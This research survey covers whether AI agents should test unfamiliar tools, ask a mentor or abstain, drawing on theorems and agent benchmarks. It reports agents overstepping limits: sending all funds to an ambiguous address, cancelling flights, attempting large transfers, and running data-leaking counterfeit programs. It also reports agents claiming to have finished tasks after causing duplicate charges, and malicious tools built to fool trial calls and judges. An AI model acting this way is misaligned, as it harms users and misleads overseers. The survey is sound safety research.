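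Even with this assumption, an agent that asks in a shrinking fraction of rounds has, in general, a worst-case regret that approaches 1 as $T$ grows. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help in the others. An agent that asks about only a few sections has to guess in the rest, and it guesses wrong about half the time. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, with $L=1$, and the agent asks 100 times. Each wrong guess carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, but the agent makes about 500,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

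That mentor is so hard to imitate because its behaviour has no pattern. If the mentor's policy instead belongs to a class that an agent could learn from examples in a setting without catastrophes, and the agent knows the class, it can bring both its regret and its rate of asking down to 0 as $T$ grows. The technical condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that aren't too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many unrelated answers a class of policies can produce.

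The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In occasional, randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of the candidates that would have answered differently, which keeps the number of mistakes small. In other rounds it picks a candidate according to the weights. The agent takes the action that candidate proposes if the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar situation, and otherwise it asks the mentor. This check keeps each mistake from being too dangerous.

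The rate of asking falls slowly, however. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the guarantee allows the agent to ask in a fraction of rounds roughly proportional to

$$T^{-1/(4n+2)}$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10 per cent of a million rounds when $n=1$ and 72 per cent when $n=10$. These are upper limits, and an agent might ask far fewer questions in practice. But a tool call has many more than ten relevant features, so the result doesn't yet guarantee that a company's agents would ask much less often.

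Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that also have a job to do. The environment has infinitely many possible states and is never reset, and some of the agent's moves are irreversible. Regret is now the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point minus the total the agent earns. An agent in Hell therefore no longer counts as a success, since the mentor would have gone to Heaven. Under local generalization and the same kind of learnability condition, both the average regret per step and the rate of asking still go to 0.

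The last step of their proof shows, surprisingly, that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Roughly, the agent never sees the probabilities of catastrophe, so its guarantee has to hold whatever they are, including when they equal the chances of ending up in particular states. An agent that matches the mentor on all of these chances visits much the same states and so earns much the same reward.

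### What the mentor has to know

All these results compare the agent with its mentor, so the agent may be no safer than the mentor is. If the mentor doesn't know whether `job_17` or `job_18` erases the database, the agent can follow its advice perfectly, have zero regret and still destroy the database half the time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

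Many tools may have no such mentor, for example because the developer has left, the vendor's support line is closed, or the manager who assigned the task has never seen the tool. The theorems also assume that the answer arrives before the agent has to act, but a real agent may be working at three in the morning, when nobody is available. Liaw and Plaut studied agents without mentors partly because providing a human supervisor for every agent may become impractical as the number of agents grows. If the task can wait, the agent can abstain until somebody answers.

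It also matters what the agent asks for. With an approval prompt, a person judges the agent's plan, whereas in the theorems the mentor shows what it would do itself. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, explores only by letting its mentor choose the action. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never has to defer. Cohen and colleagues agree that a veto is better if the mentor can recognise every dangerous action, but they suspect that in complex environments a mentor may miss a dangerous plan that it would never have come up with itself.

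This seems right for `sync_contacts`, since the word "test" may be enough to get a manager's approval. If the agent instead asks her how she would add the new customers, she might say that she exports them to a spreadsheet and uploads it on the newsletter's website. The agent then no longer needs the tool, even though she hasn't said what it does and may not know.

### Permission to quit

The theorems assume an agent that abstains or asks whenever its algorithm tells it to. Language-model agents are less reliable, but a few sentences of instruction make some of them much more so. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. The user's instructions leave out something important, and the simulated environment is designed to make the agent fail.

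Each agent worked under three sets of instructions. The standard version didn't mention quitting. Another said the agent could quit at any time, and the strictest said it must quit in certain situations, such as when it didn't know enough to judge whether its actions might do harm. An agent facing `sync_contacts` is in almost exactly that situation. The strict version also told the agent not to quit if it could first learn more through safe actions, which would let it read documentation but not make a doubtful test call.

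A judge model, Qwen3-32B, rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Permission to quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17, while the strict instruction raised it by 0.40 overall and by 0.64 among the six proprietary models. Average helpfulness fell by just 0.03.

| Model | Safety, standard → strict | Helpfulness, standard → strict | Tasks quit under strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
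| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The average drop in helpfulness is small partly because the open models as a group became slightly more helpful. Among the proprietary models, which responded most to the instruction, helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Most of the agents also weren't very helpful to begin with. A score of 1 means only a small chance that the agent did what the user wanted, so an agent at that level loses little helpfulness by quitting. Claude 4 Sonnet quit almost three quarters of its tasks and its helpfulness barely fell, which would be hard to repeat with tasks it normally completes.

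These tasks tested agents on vague instructions rather than unfamiliar tools, and a single model scored everything, including its own runs. Still, the strict instruction is easy to add, and the safety gains for several models are too large to dismiss as a scoring artifact.

### Recognising a risk and taking it anyway

One of Bonagiri and colleagues' examples suggests why permission to quit had so little effect on its own. The user asks the agent to send all his bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Given only permission to quit, the agent recognises that the request is ambiguous, decides that being helpful means finishing the task, and sends everything to the first address.

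Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*. They collected 328 ToolEmu runs in which an agent had done something risky, and turned each into three tests. In the knowledge test, a model read a general description, such as an agent deleting files from a full disk without checking whether they mattered, and judged whether this was risky. In the identification test, it read the full record of the run and made the same judgment. In the execution test, it took over the run just before the risky step and continued the task.

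The models passed more than 98 per cent of the knowledge tests, 60.3 to 88.4 per cent of the identification tests, and only 4.8 to 25.6 per cent of the execution tests. The gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it wasn't clearly smaller for more capable models, or for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

The scores may overstate the gap. Every case was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have passed all the knowledge and identification tests. The researchers also chose cases in which some agent had already gone wrong, so the execution scores are lower than they would be in ordinary work. Still, the models often took actions of a kind they would call dangerous if asked.

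Tang and colleagues used this to build a remedy. Before the agent acts, a second copy of the same model reads a general description of the proposed action and flags it if it looks risky. Across eight models, this raised the average pass rate on the execution test from about 14 to 69 per cent. A checker like this could stop an agent from sending an email that the model can recognise as risky, but it can't determine whether `sync_contacts` sends email. At most, it can flag that an unfamiliar tool's effects are unknown.

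Most of Tang and colleagues' models date from 2024. Newer models reason better about risk, but the gap remains. *AURA-Eval* (2026) includes scenarios in which the agent has no safe way to complete the task. GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly worked out what could go wrong in 58 to 67 per cent of these cases, though about 20 per cent of their outputs showed no awareness of the risk. Noticing a risk wasn't enough to make models safe. Their unsafe actions fell most sharply when they also assessed the risk, but even then they sometimes went ahead. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark of risky third-party add-ons for agents, has a category for agents that report a danger and proceed regardless, or warn the user only after the damage is done. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in one simulated domain, models that followed the rules when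 they could only write text sometimes broke them once they had tools.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It uses 263 pairs of tasks, generated by an automated pipeline, that differ in a single detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask, for example because the instructions contradict each other or a tool it needs to check something is missing. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0. Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6 per cent of the tasks where they should have acted, but held back in only 59.1 per cent of those where they should have refused or asked.

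The models were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to look something up. Seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Three tried to transfer $5 million from a simulated bank account and failed only because it didn't hold enough money. In 74 per cent of the failures where the warning sign appeared during the task, the agent had already seen it and carried on.

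That last figure is a reason not to leave the decision to the model alone. In Plaut and colleagues' algorithms, the rule that sends the agent to its mentor is part of the program, so the agent can't detect that a situation is unfamiliar and then act anyway. Developers could do something similar with software that blocks an agent's first call to any tool not on record and asks a person whether to allow it. As the record grew, the questions would become rarer, provided the people answering them know the tools.

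## When a test call does as much harm as a real one

Suppose an agent asks before its first call to an unknown tool, and the person says to try it with dummy data first. That advice assumes that made-up values do less harm than real ones, so that the harm share λ in the earlier calculation is low. On a live system, λ is often close to 1 and can exceed it, so a test may be worse than making the real call straight away.

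People make the same assumption. On 17 June 2021, the streaming service HBO Max emailed some of its customers with the subject line "Integration Test Email #1". (An integration test checks whether the parts of a software system work together.) The email's only text was "This template is used by integration tests only." A reporter received a copy at 5:43 pm Pacific time, according to NextTV's *HBO Max Sends Test Email to Some Subs, Blames Intern*. The Washington Examiner reported that about an hour later, the company said it had sent the email to part of its mailing list by mistake and that an intern was responsible.

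The email contained dummy text but went to real subscribers. The harm was small, since many subscribers were merely confused, as KSAT's *yes it was the intern* (2021) reported, and others joked about it. Sending the same people a test of the company's cancellation notice could have done more damage. HBO Max was testing its own system rather than an unfamiliar tool, and it didn't explain in its statement how the test came to use the real list. But an agent can make this kind of mistake in several ways.

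### Dummy values that mean something

Suppose a user wants to remove twelve duplicates from an address book of 40,000 entries, and the agent has a tool called `delete_contacts(filter)`. To see what the tool returns, the agent calls it with an empty filter, expecting it to match nothing. But this tool, like many systems, treats an empty filter as no restriction and deletes all 40,000. Similarly, in SQL, the usual language for databases, a DELETE command without a condition deletes every row of a table. The real call would have removed only twelve entries, so λ is far above 1.

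A made-up email address may belong to someone. If an agent tests `share_file` by sharing a draft contract with a plausible address at a popular mail provider, a stranger may be able to read the contract. The agent can withdraw access a minute later, but by then the stranger may have a copy.

A call with an unknown identifier can also create a record, as in the version of `sync_contacts` that silently created a "test" list. An "upsert" is an operation that updates a record if it exists and creates it otherwise. Calling a record "test" doesn't make the software treat it differently. For example, the sample request in *Idempotent requests*, a documentation page from the payment company Stripe, creates a customer described as "My First Test Customer". The sample uses a test-mode key, but with a live key the same request would add that customer to a business's real records.

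An agent can lower λ by testing on an object it created rather than on a value that should refer to nothing. For `delete_contacts`, it could add a contact with an odd name, use a search tool to check that the filter matches only that contact, and then delete it. For `share_file`, it could share an empty file with a mailbox it controls. Testing this way removes the risk that a harmless-looking value means "all", but it doesn't help if the tool ignores the filter and deletes every contact.

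### Defaults the agent leaves in place

A call also uses the default value of every optional parameter the agent doesn't set. In the worst version of `sync_contacts`, `notify` defaulted to true, so a test with a dummy list and a real call with the customer newsletter would both have emailed the whole address book.

According to Google's *Method: permissions.create*, for example, Google Drive's sharing function has an optional `sendNotificationEmail` argument that defaults to true when someone shares a file with a user or a group. An agent that shares a file only to see what the function returns will therefore email the other person unless it sets the argument to false. The email must stay on when the call transfers ownership of the file, according to Google's reference for programmers.

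Setting every argument explicitly, including the optional ones, can prevent this harm, but only if the agent can see them. Redwolf Sports Media (2024), in *how to disable sending notifications when sharing google drive folders*, asked about this email on the forum of Zapier, a service that connects apps. A Zapier employee replied that its Google Drive integration had no option to turn the email off, and blamed a limitation in Google's interface. Google's own documentation seems to contradict that explanation, but the user still couldn't turn the email off through Zapier. An agent using such an integration couldn't turn it off for a test call either, because the argument wouldn't be in the tool's schema.

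Many of the tools agents use are thin layers over existing services, so they probably inherit these defaults. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a finding by Mastouri and colleagues that 92 per cent of the protocol's tools do little more than pass calls on to such a service. It also warns developers not to assume that a tool offers everything the underlying service does.

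Explicit arguments can be wrong too. An agent that sets `mode="replace"` on `sync_contacts`, believing it replaces only outdated entries, may wipe the list. `notify=false` is a safer guess because its meaning is fairly clear, although a tool could use `notify` for something else, such as a message to the administrator.

### Effects that ignore the arguments

Some tools do the same thing whatever the agent passes to them. Suppose an agent finds `rotate_key()`, which replaces the secret key that a company's programs use to log in to a service. The tool takes no arguments, so the agent can't test it with a dummy input. If the tool cancels the old key immediately, every program that still uses that key stops working, whether or not the agent meant the call as a test, so λ is exactly 1.

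A credit-check tool may charge $30 per search even if it finds nobody called "Test Person". A tool that checks a one-time login code uses up the code, so the user has to request another. Calling `page_engineer(message="test")` at night wakes the engineer on call, because the alarm sounds before anyone reads the message.

These harms vary greatly in severity, although λ is 1 for all of them. If the worst result is a $30 fee and the user wants a credit check anyway, the agent should probably skip the test and run the real check. If the worst result is that a hospital's software can't log in, the agent shouldn't call the tool until it knows more.

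An agent can sometimes reduce the harm of a test call. If the rotation tool lets it choose which key to replace, the agent can create a spare key and rotate that one. It can warn the engineer before sending the alert, or test the login tool when a new code is easy to get. But a tool like `rotate_key()` has only one possible target, so changing the input can't help. The agent then has to read the code, ask someone, or not call the tool.

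`sync_contacts` has a milder form of this problem. The agent can choose the destination list, or even create one for the test, but no argument limits which contacts the tool copies, so even the smallest test copies the whole address book.

### Chains of events

A test call that is harmless in itself can still start something harmful. Many services use *webhooks*, automatic messages sent to another program when something changes. Suppose an agent tests an online shop's `create_order` tool with one cheap item and a dummy customer name. The shop's software sends a webhook to the warehouse, where a worker packs the item. The agent deletes the order ten minutes later, but the parcel is already out for delivery.

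In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) give an example of what they call a "phantom compensation". An agent sends a supplier an offer and then withdraws it, but the supplier has already acted on the offer. The withdrawal succeeds, but the supplier's action remains, and the agent has no tool that can reverse it. They also point out that a call such as `book_flight` is a single step for the caller, but the airline's system may carry out many further steps that the caller never sees.

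Scheduled jobs can delay the harm until the agent has finished. If `sync_contacts` creates a full copy of the address book at four in the afternoon, there may be no further effect until midnight, when another program sends the weekly newsletter to every list in the system. Customers on both the original list and the copy then get it twice. Replication, which automatically copies changes from one database to others, usually works much faster. If an agent deletes a record, the copies may lose it within seconds, so they are no use as a backup. *Remediation*, an essay on repairing agents' mistakes, includes corrupted data that triggers other systems in its list of failures that can cause cascading damage.

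People and other agents can also act on test data. Trofimov and Novikov describe a workflow in which one part reserves a meeting room temporarily, another sends invitations naming that room, and the first then cancels the reservation. A test booking could leave guests with the wrong room on their invitations in the same way, even though cancelling it would restore the room's calendar exactly.

The agent can reduce these risks by keeping its test object where nothing reacts to it, such as in a draft order or an inactive mailing list, and by deleting it before the next scheduled job runs. Trofimov and Novikov argue that once someone outside the system can react to a change, the only thing a developer can enforce is whether and when that person sees it. For example, a shop could hold new orders for ten minutes before telling the warehouse.

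An agent often can't find out whether such a delay exists. Trofimov and Novikov examined how 98,291 tools on public Model Context Protocol servers use the protocol's standard annotations. The annotations give only coarse hints about a call and can't fully describe any of the safeguards that Trofimov and Novikov consider necessary.

### When the test and the real call both count

Suppose an agent has to charge a customer $49 for a subscription but doesn't understand the `charge_card` tool. A made-up customer number produces only an error, so the agent tests the tool with the real customer and the real amount. The tool returns "accepted". The agent takes this to mean that its arguments have the right form and makes what it thinks is the real call, which charges the customer a second $49, for a total of $98.

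If the agent had realised that the test had completed the task, it could have stopped at $49. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, distinguishes between the request sent over the network, the lasting change on the service, and the result the task required. The agent confused these three things and made two requests, which caused two lasting changes when the task required one.

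The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, a unique piece of text, ideally a long random string according to Stripe, that the caller attaches to a request. In the first version of its interface, Stripe saves its reply to the first request with a given key. If the key is used again, Stripe returns the saved reply and doesn't charge the card again. An agent that used one key for both the test and the real call would therefore charge the customer $49 in total. Shopify's *Idempotent requests* lists similar requests that accept keys, including those that process card payments or create billing attempts for subscriptions.

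A key prevents the second charge but not the first, so it doesn't make a test safe if the charge itself was a mistake. Stripe also compares the arguments of the two requests and returns an error if they differ, so a test on a dummy customer can't share a key with the real call. The key therefore protects only tests made with exactly the real values, and such a test is the real call, made before the agent knows what the call does.

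The agent also has to attach the key to its first call. If it tests without one and adds it later, Stripe has nothing to compare the second request with. Stripe may also delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and it then treats a retry with the same key as a new request.

### How often agents repeat an action

Nobody seems to have measured how often a test call and a real call cause the same effect twice, but there is good evidence on a closely related mistake. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) studied what agents do when a call fails and its result is unclear, and asked whether the model, the software that runs it (the *harness*) or the tool's *contract* is the best place to prevent duplicates. The contract is what the tool guarantees, such as whether it accepts idempotency keys and whether the agent can check what happened.

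Li built a sandbox with six simulated services, for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software releases. In each run, an agent had an ordinary office task, such as billing three customers, and the sandbox made a chosen call go wrong. The sandbox also recorded every change that took effect. Any extra change counted as a duplicate, even if the agent later reversed it, because a customer who gets a refund has still been charged twice. The study covered 25,930 runs with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

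The results depended heavily on what had gone wrong. The table leaves out GPT-4.1, which didn't complete all its runs.

| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate, six frontier models | Runs with a duplicate, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the service reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| It was still on its way and took effect later | 56% | 70–71% |
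| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models handled lost replies well because they checked before trying again. If an email was already in the Sent folder, they didn't send another. But checking failed when the first request was still on its way, because the agent found nothing, sent the request again, and both took effect. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent saw only a normal success message, so nothing prompted it to check.

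Li proves that careful checking can't solve the delayed case in general. Suppose a request to send an email times out. Either it is lost, or it will take effect later, and the Sent folder is empty in both cases. If the request is lost, an agent that is certain to finish the task within time $T$ must send it again within that time. Until the original takes effect and becomes visible, the agent makes the same observations in both cases, so it also sends the request again when the original is merely late. If new emails take time $d$ to appear in the Sent folder, the agent is certain to cause a duplicate whenever

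$$\text{delay of the original request} > T + d$$

Waiting helps if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When every late request took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99 per cent of runs exactly right. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even software that waited an hour got only 84 per cent right.

Li calculated how much each of the three possible causes contributed to a statistical model's predictions of duplicates. Where checking could reveal what had happened, the choice of language model accounted for 53 per cent of what the statistical model could explain, and the contract for 30 per cent. Where checking couldn't reveal it, the contract accounted for 81 per cent and the language model for only 8. In a separate comparison of four harnesses, the harness accounted for 3 per cent in the first kind of case and nothing in the second.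 These shares depend on the faults and contracts Li chose, so they wouldn't be the same for every company's tools.

Li tested the contract more directly by letting every tool that could cause a duplicate accept an idempotency key, and changing nothing else. The duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. Agents attached keys in 98 per cent of the runs with faults. Nearly all the remaining duplicates among delayed requests occurred because the agent had sent its first attempt without a key, and in two cases it had made up a new key for the retry.

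The harness can still do damage if it repeats calls automatically. When Li added a common kind of retry, which resends a failed request up to three times without notifying the model, the share of runs with exactly the right effects fell from 72 to 50 per cent. An agent that makes one test call through such a harness may unknowingly make several, and if each one emails everyone in the address book, the test does more harm than a single real call.

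These experiments used simulated services, and the agents were trying to complete tasks rather than investigate tools. Li also instructed them to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates from delayed requests rose from 58 to 71 per cent in a comparison of six models. Most users don't add such an instruction, so duplicates may be more common in ordinary work.

Two of the findings are worrying for test calls in particular. Agents were no more careful with emails and comments, which they couldn't take back, than with actions they could reverse. In 90 per cent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a user would have had little reason to look for a second charge.

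Frontier models caused duplicates in 28 to 31 per cent of runs when they had a poor way to look up the result of an action that wasn't safe to repeat, but in only 13 per cent when they had no way to look it up. Without a lookup, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew the answer.

### Most tools only read

Someone could accept all of this and still think that test calls are usually safe, because most tools only look things up. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gives this objection some support. Stein used a language model to sort 177,436 public tools by function. About half (50.6 per cent) read or fetch data, 13.4 per cent analyse it, and 36 per cent act on something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

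Tools that act make up a larger share of downloads than of published tools. Stein found that their share of downloads grew from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. Downloads don't show how often agents call a tool, and Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers to download figures. Still, an agent in an office is probably more likely to encounter a tool that changes something than the count of published tools suggests.

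Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best figure in support of the objection. Of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made with its Claude models, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. Claude itself made these judgments, and Anthropic couldn't tell real work from simulations. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where agents often work on files they can restore.

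That 0.8 per cent is an average over all calls, most of them presumably to tools the agents already understood. An agent considering `sync_contacts` has more specific information. The name suggests that the tool changes something, the description is vague, and one argument seems to be about notifying people. A call to it is surely more likely to have an irreversible effect than a call to a weather tool.

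Even if the chance of harm really were 0.8 per cent, the right choice would still depend on the size of the possible loss. In the earlier calculation, with a possible gain of 10 and a possible loss of 1,000, a direct call would be worth about 1.9 and testing first with λ = 1 about 0.5, so the agent should skip the test and make the real call. If the possible loss were 10,000, the direct call would be worth about −70 and the test about −79, so the agent should abstain, even though the tool is more than 99 per cent likely to be harmless.

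A sensible policy would let agents freely test tools they have good reason to believe only read data, as long as those tools don't charge for each call or send private information to outsiders. Most of the tools that make the average look reassuring are probably of this kind. For other tools, an agent should estimate the harm of the exact call it plans to make, including its defaults and anything the call may set off, before assuming that a dummy value makes the test safe.

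## When a harmless test says little about the real call

An agent calls `sync_contacts` with `list_id="test"` and gets back "error: list not found". Nothing has changed and nobody has received an email. The agent has learned that the tool expects an existing list, but not whether syncing one emails the contacts. The tool stopped at the list lookup, before any step that could send email, so it would have returned this error either way.

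The test did no harm, so its harm share λ is 0. But its detection rate s, the chance that it exposes a harmful tool, may also be close to 0. Such a test is worth almost nothing in the earlier calculation, and it becomes dangerous if the agent treats the clean result as permission to make the real call.

### How much a clean test should reassure

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a tool is harmful after a test has raised no alarm:

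$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Here $p$ is the chance, before the test, that a tool is harmful, and $f$ is the false alarm rate. If $p=0.05$ and $f=0.05$, then 500 of 10,000 unfamiliar tools are harmful, and 9,025 of the 9,500 harmless tools pass the test.

With a good test ($s=0.9$), 50 harmful tools also pass, so the chance that a passing tool is harmful is 50 in 9,075, the 0.55 per cent of the earlier example. With a weak test ($s=0.2$), 400 harmful tools pass, and the chance is 400 in 9,425, or about 4.2 per cent. The weak test barely lowers the agent's initial estimate of 5 per cent, leaving it far above the 0.99 per cent below which a real call was worthwhile.

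"List not found" is even weaker evidence. Harmful and harmless versions of the tool return it equally often, so $s$ equals $f$ and the chance of harm stays at 5 per cent.

Repeating a weak test is of limited help. With $s=0.2$, the agent would need ten clean results in a row to get below 0.99 per cent, and a harmless tool would have a 40 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm over those ten calls. This calculation also assumes that the results are independent, but if the first call stopped at the list name, the other nine will stop there too.

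Software testers have a model of why a test misses a fault. As *FLIMs* (2025) explains, a test reveals a fault only if it reaches the faulty code, the fault puts the program into a wrong state, that state affects the output, and whoever checks the output notices the error. An agent's test call can miss a fault at any of these steps. The model doesn't separately account for a tool that behaves differently because someone is testing it, since ordinary bugs don't depend on that.

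### Tests that stop at validation

When a tool rejects a dummy input, the agent learns only what a valid argument looks like. That may be all it needs to know about a lookup tool, but if the tool sends or deletes things, the agent needs to know about the code that does this, which the rejected call never ran.

Helpful error messages can make this worse. The agent might first learn that the list has to exist, then that `mode` must be "merge" or "replace", then that `notify` must be true or false. After three harmless calls, it has a complete set of valid arguments and probably concludes that it understands the tool. But the fourth call, the real one, is the first to run the code that copies contacts and sends messages.

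### Effects that don't appear in the reply

A test may run all the relevant code and still show no sign of a problem. `sync_contacts` can email the whole address book and return "ok", just as it does when it emails nobody. Programmers call a similar problem in their own tests "coincidental correctness". *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) studies tests that pass even though the faulty code ran and put the program into a wrong state.

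Sometimes the reply itself is wrong but looks right. For *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi sent queries with plausible mistakes to 15 public research services. Eleven of them reported success at least once while returning a wrong or incomplete result. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record, which gave totals up to 691 times too large. Those services only look things up, but a deletion tool that ignored its filter in the same way would empty the address book and still report success. The agent would notice only if it checked the address book.

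Agents do notice some wrong replies. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), they treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8 per cent, so $s$ was about 0.59 for these quiet faults. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials in which the call had succeeded, so $f$ was about 0.27. The quiet faults in these trials at least changed the reply.

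In *SINGED*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) built programs whose faults leave no trace there. They started from a real incident in which someone published a copy of OpenAI's tool for removing personal information from documents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The copy did the same job but also loaded software for stealing data.

For each task, such as redacting a document or transcribing speech, Xu and colleagues wrote three programs with similar names. All three produced the same correct output, but one, the counterfeit, also did something the task didn't require. Depending on the task, it made a network request that represented a data leak, wrote a file outside its folder, or read an unrelated file. The researchers ran every program in a sandbox beforehand and kept a set only if the outputs matched and the counterfeit alone had the extra effect.

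Someone who sees only the request, the input and the output provably cannot tell the counterfeit from a harmless program better than chance, because the evidence is identical in both cases. For a test call, this means that $s$ equals $f$, so an agent that judges by output alone learns nothing about the extra effect, even from a thousand correct results.

The agents in the experiments could do better than that, since they could read each program's code before running it, but they often didn't read enough. In the first study, which covered four models and 180 runs, every output was correct, but agents ran the counterfeit in 27 of the 60 runs where it came first in the list. In all 27, the agent had inspected only one program. Agents never ran the counterfeit when it came second or third. In a wider comparison of 20 models, agents ran the counterfeit in 167 of 1,500 runs, and it was first in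 the list in 162 of those.

Xu and colleagues then added one-sentence instructions and compared the results on the same 323 cases:

| Instruction to the agent | Cases in which it ran the counterfeit |
|---|---|
| None | 132 (41%) |
| Inspect the program you selected | 82 (25%) |
| Judge whether each external action is necessary | 74 (23%) |
| Deliberate before choosing | 54 (17%) |
| Compare all the programs | 24 (7%) |

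Comparing the programs helped far more than inspecting them, perhaps because a stray network request stands out when the other two programs don't make one. Seeing the code wasn't enough by itself, since in one block of 60 runs without extra instructions, every agent that ran the counterfeit had first opened the file containing the telltale line.

Comparing didn't reliably help on other tasks. On two tasks that Xu and colleagues had held back, agents ran the counterfeit in 25 of 60 runs when told to compare and in 26 of 60 when told to deliberate. On modified versions of public software packages, the count fell from 36 to 26 of 162 with comparing, but that difference could be due to chance.

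An agent that needs `sync_contacts` is in a worse position because it has nothing to compare the tool with. Seven of the models always chose correctly among three programs, but when the counterfeit was the only program available, they ran it in 55 of 175 cases. They were apparently good at picking the best option but less reliable at refusing a bad one.

### Conditions the test lacked

Some tools cause harm only under conditions that the test lacks. Suppose `sync_contacts` emails a list's existing members whenever someone joins. A test on an empty list sends no email, but the real call would email the newsletter's 12,000 members.

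Scale can matter even when the tool does the same thing each time. Sending three messages works, but sending 40,000 may exceed the mail provider's daily limit and block the company's other email until the next morning. Permissions matter too. When an agent tests a clean-up tool from an account with few rights, the tool may delete one of the agent's own drafts, while the same call from an administrator's account deletes everybody's drafts.

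*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the tool's author meant no harm. An agent writes a tool that unpacks an archive into a folder, and keeps it because it works. Later it uses the tool on an archive from a stranger, which contains a file path that leads outside the folder, and the tool may write the file there. The researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks like this. After a successful first use, the agents acted unsafely in the second task in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, either because the tool they had made was flawed or because they used a sound tool carelessly.

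The tool may also have changed since the test. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same inputs to 59 real tools over eleven weeks. Seven began to give different replies even though the researchers had kept the version numbers constant. An agent that relies on a colleague's clean test should therefore check its date.

### Tools that behave differently when tried

A developer may have written a tool to treat tests specially. If the code sends no emails when a name contains "test", a test call is safe but gives the agent a wrong idea of what the real call will do. A dummy email address at example.com has a similar effect, because that domain is reserved for documentation and no message sent there can bother anyone. A tool may also return a stored reply to a familiar dummy input without running its main code.

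Other tools are built to deceive. In *MCPShield*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have an agent try a new server's tools with made-up arguments before using them on real data. They recognise that a hostile server can pass this check if its reply looks right while the tool does something else, or if the tool behaves well at first and causes harm later. They therefore add isolation during real calls and a periodic review of what the tool has done. With all three measures, agents resisted 95.3 per cent of attacks on average, up from about 10 per cent with none, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the trial calls.

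*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how much trial calls reveal about tools designed to look harmless during those calls. Its benchmark has 1,970 episodes. In each, an agent makes three trial calls to a tool and then proposes a final call, which a separate program allows or blocks. The malicious tools behave plausibly during the trials and do harm only if the final call meets certain conditions. Each malicious tool is matched with a harmless control that has the same task and interface, so a program that blocks everything scores badly.

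Several existing safeguards allowed every malicious call. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge with the full record, blocked 78 per cent of the malicious calls but also 80 per cent of the harmless ones. Because its $s$ was lower than its $f$, its approval would have been slight evidence *against* a tool, raising the chance of harm from a prior of 5 per cent to 5.6 per cent.

The number of trials made a large difference in a smaller experiment with 170 episodes, half of them malicious. The judge, GPT-5.4, saw only the trial calls and their results. The table's rates for six trials were calculated from the two combined scores that Yan and colleagues report, and the last column was calculated using Bayes' rule with a prior of 5 per cent.

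| Trial calls | Malicious final calls blocked | Harmless final calls rejected | Chance that an approved tool is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 56% | 29% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 89% | 27% | 0.8% |

After one or two trials the judge accepted every call, so those trials were no use. Six trials gave the best result, but the judge still rejected more than a quarter of the harmless calls, which might be too many for a company.

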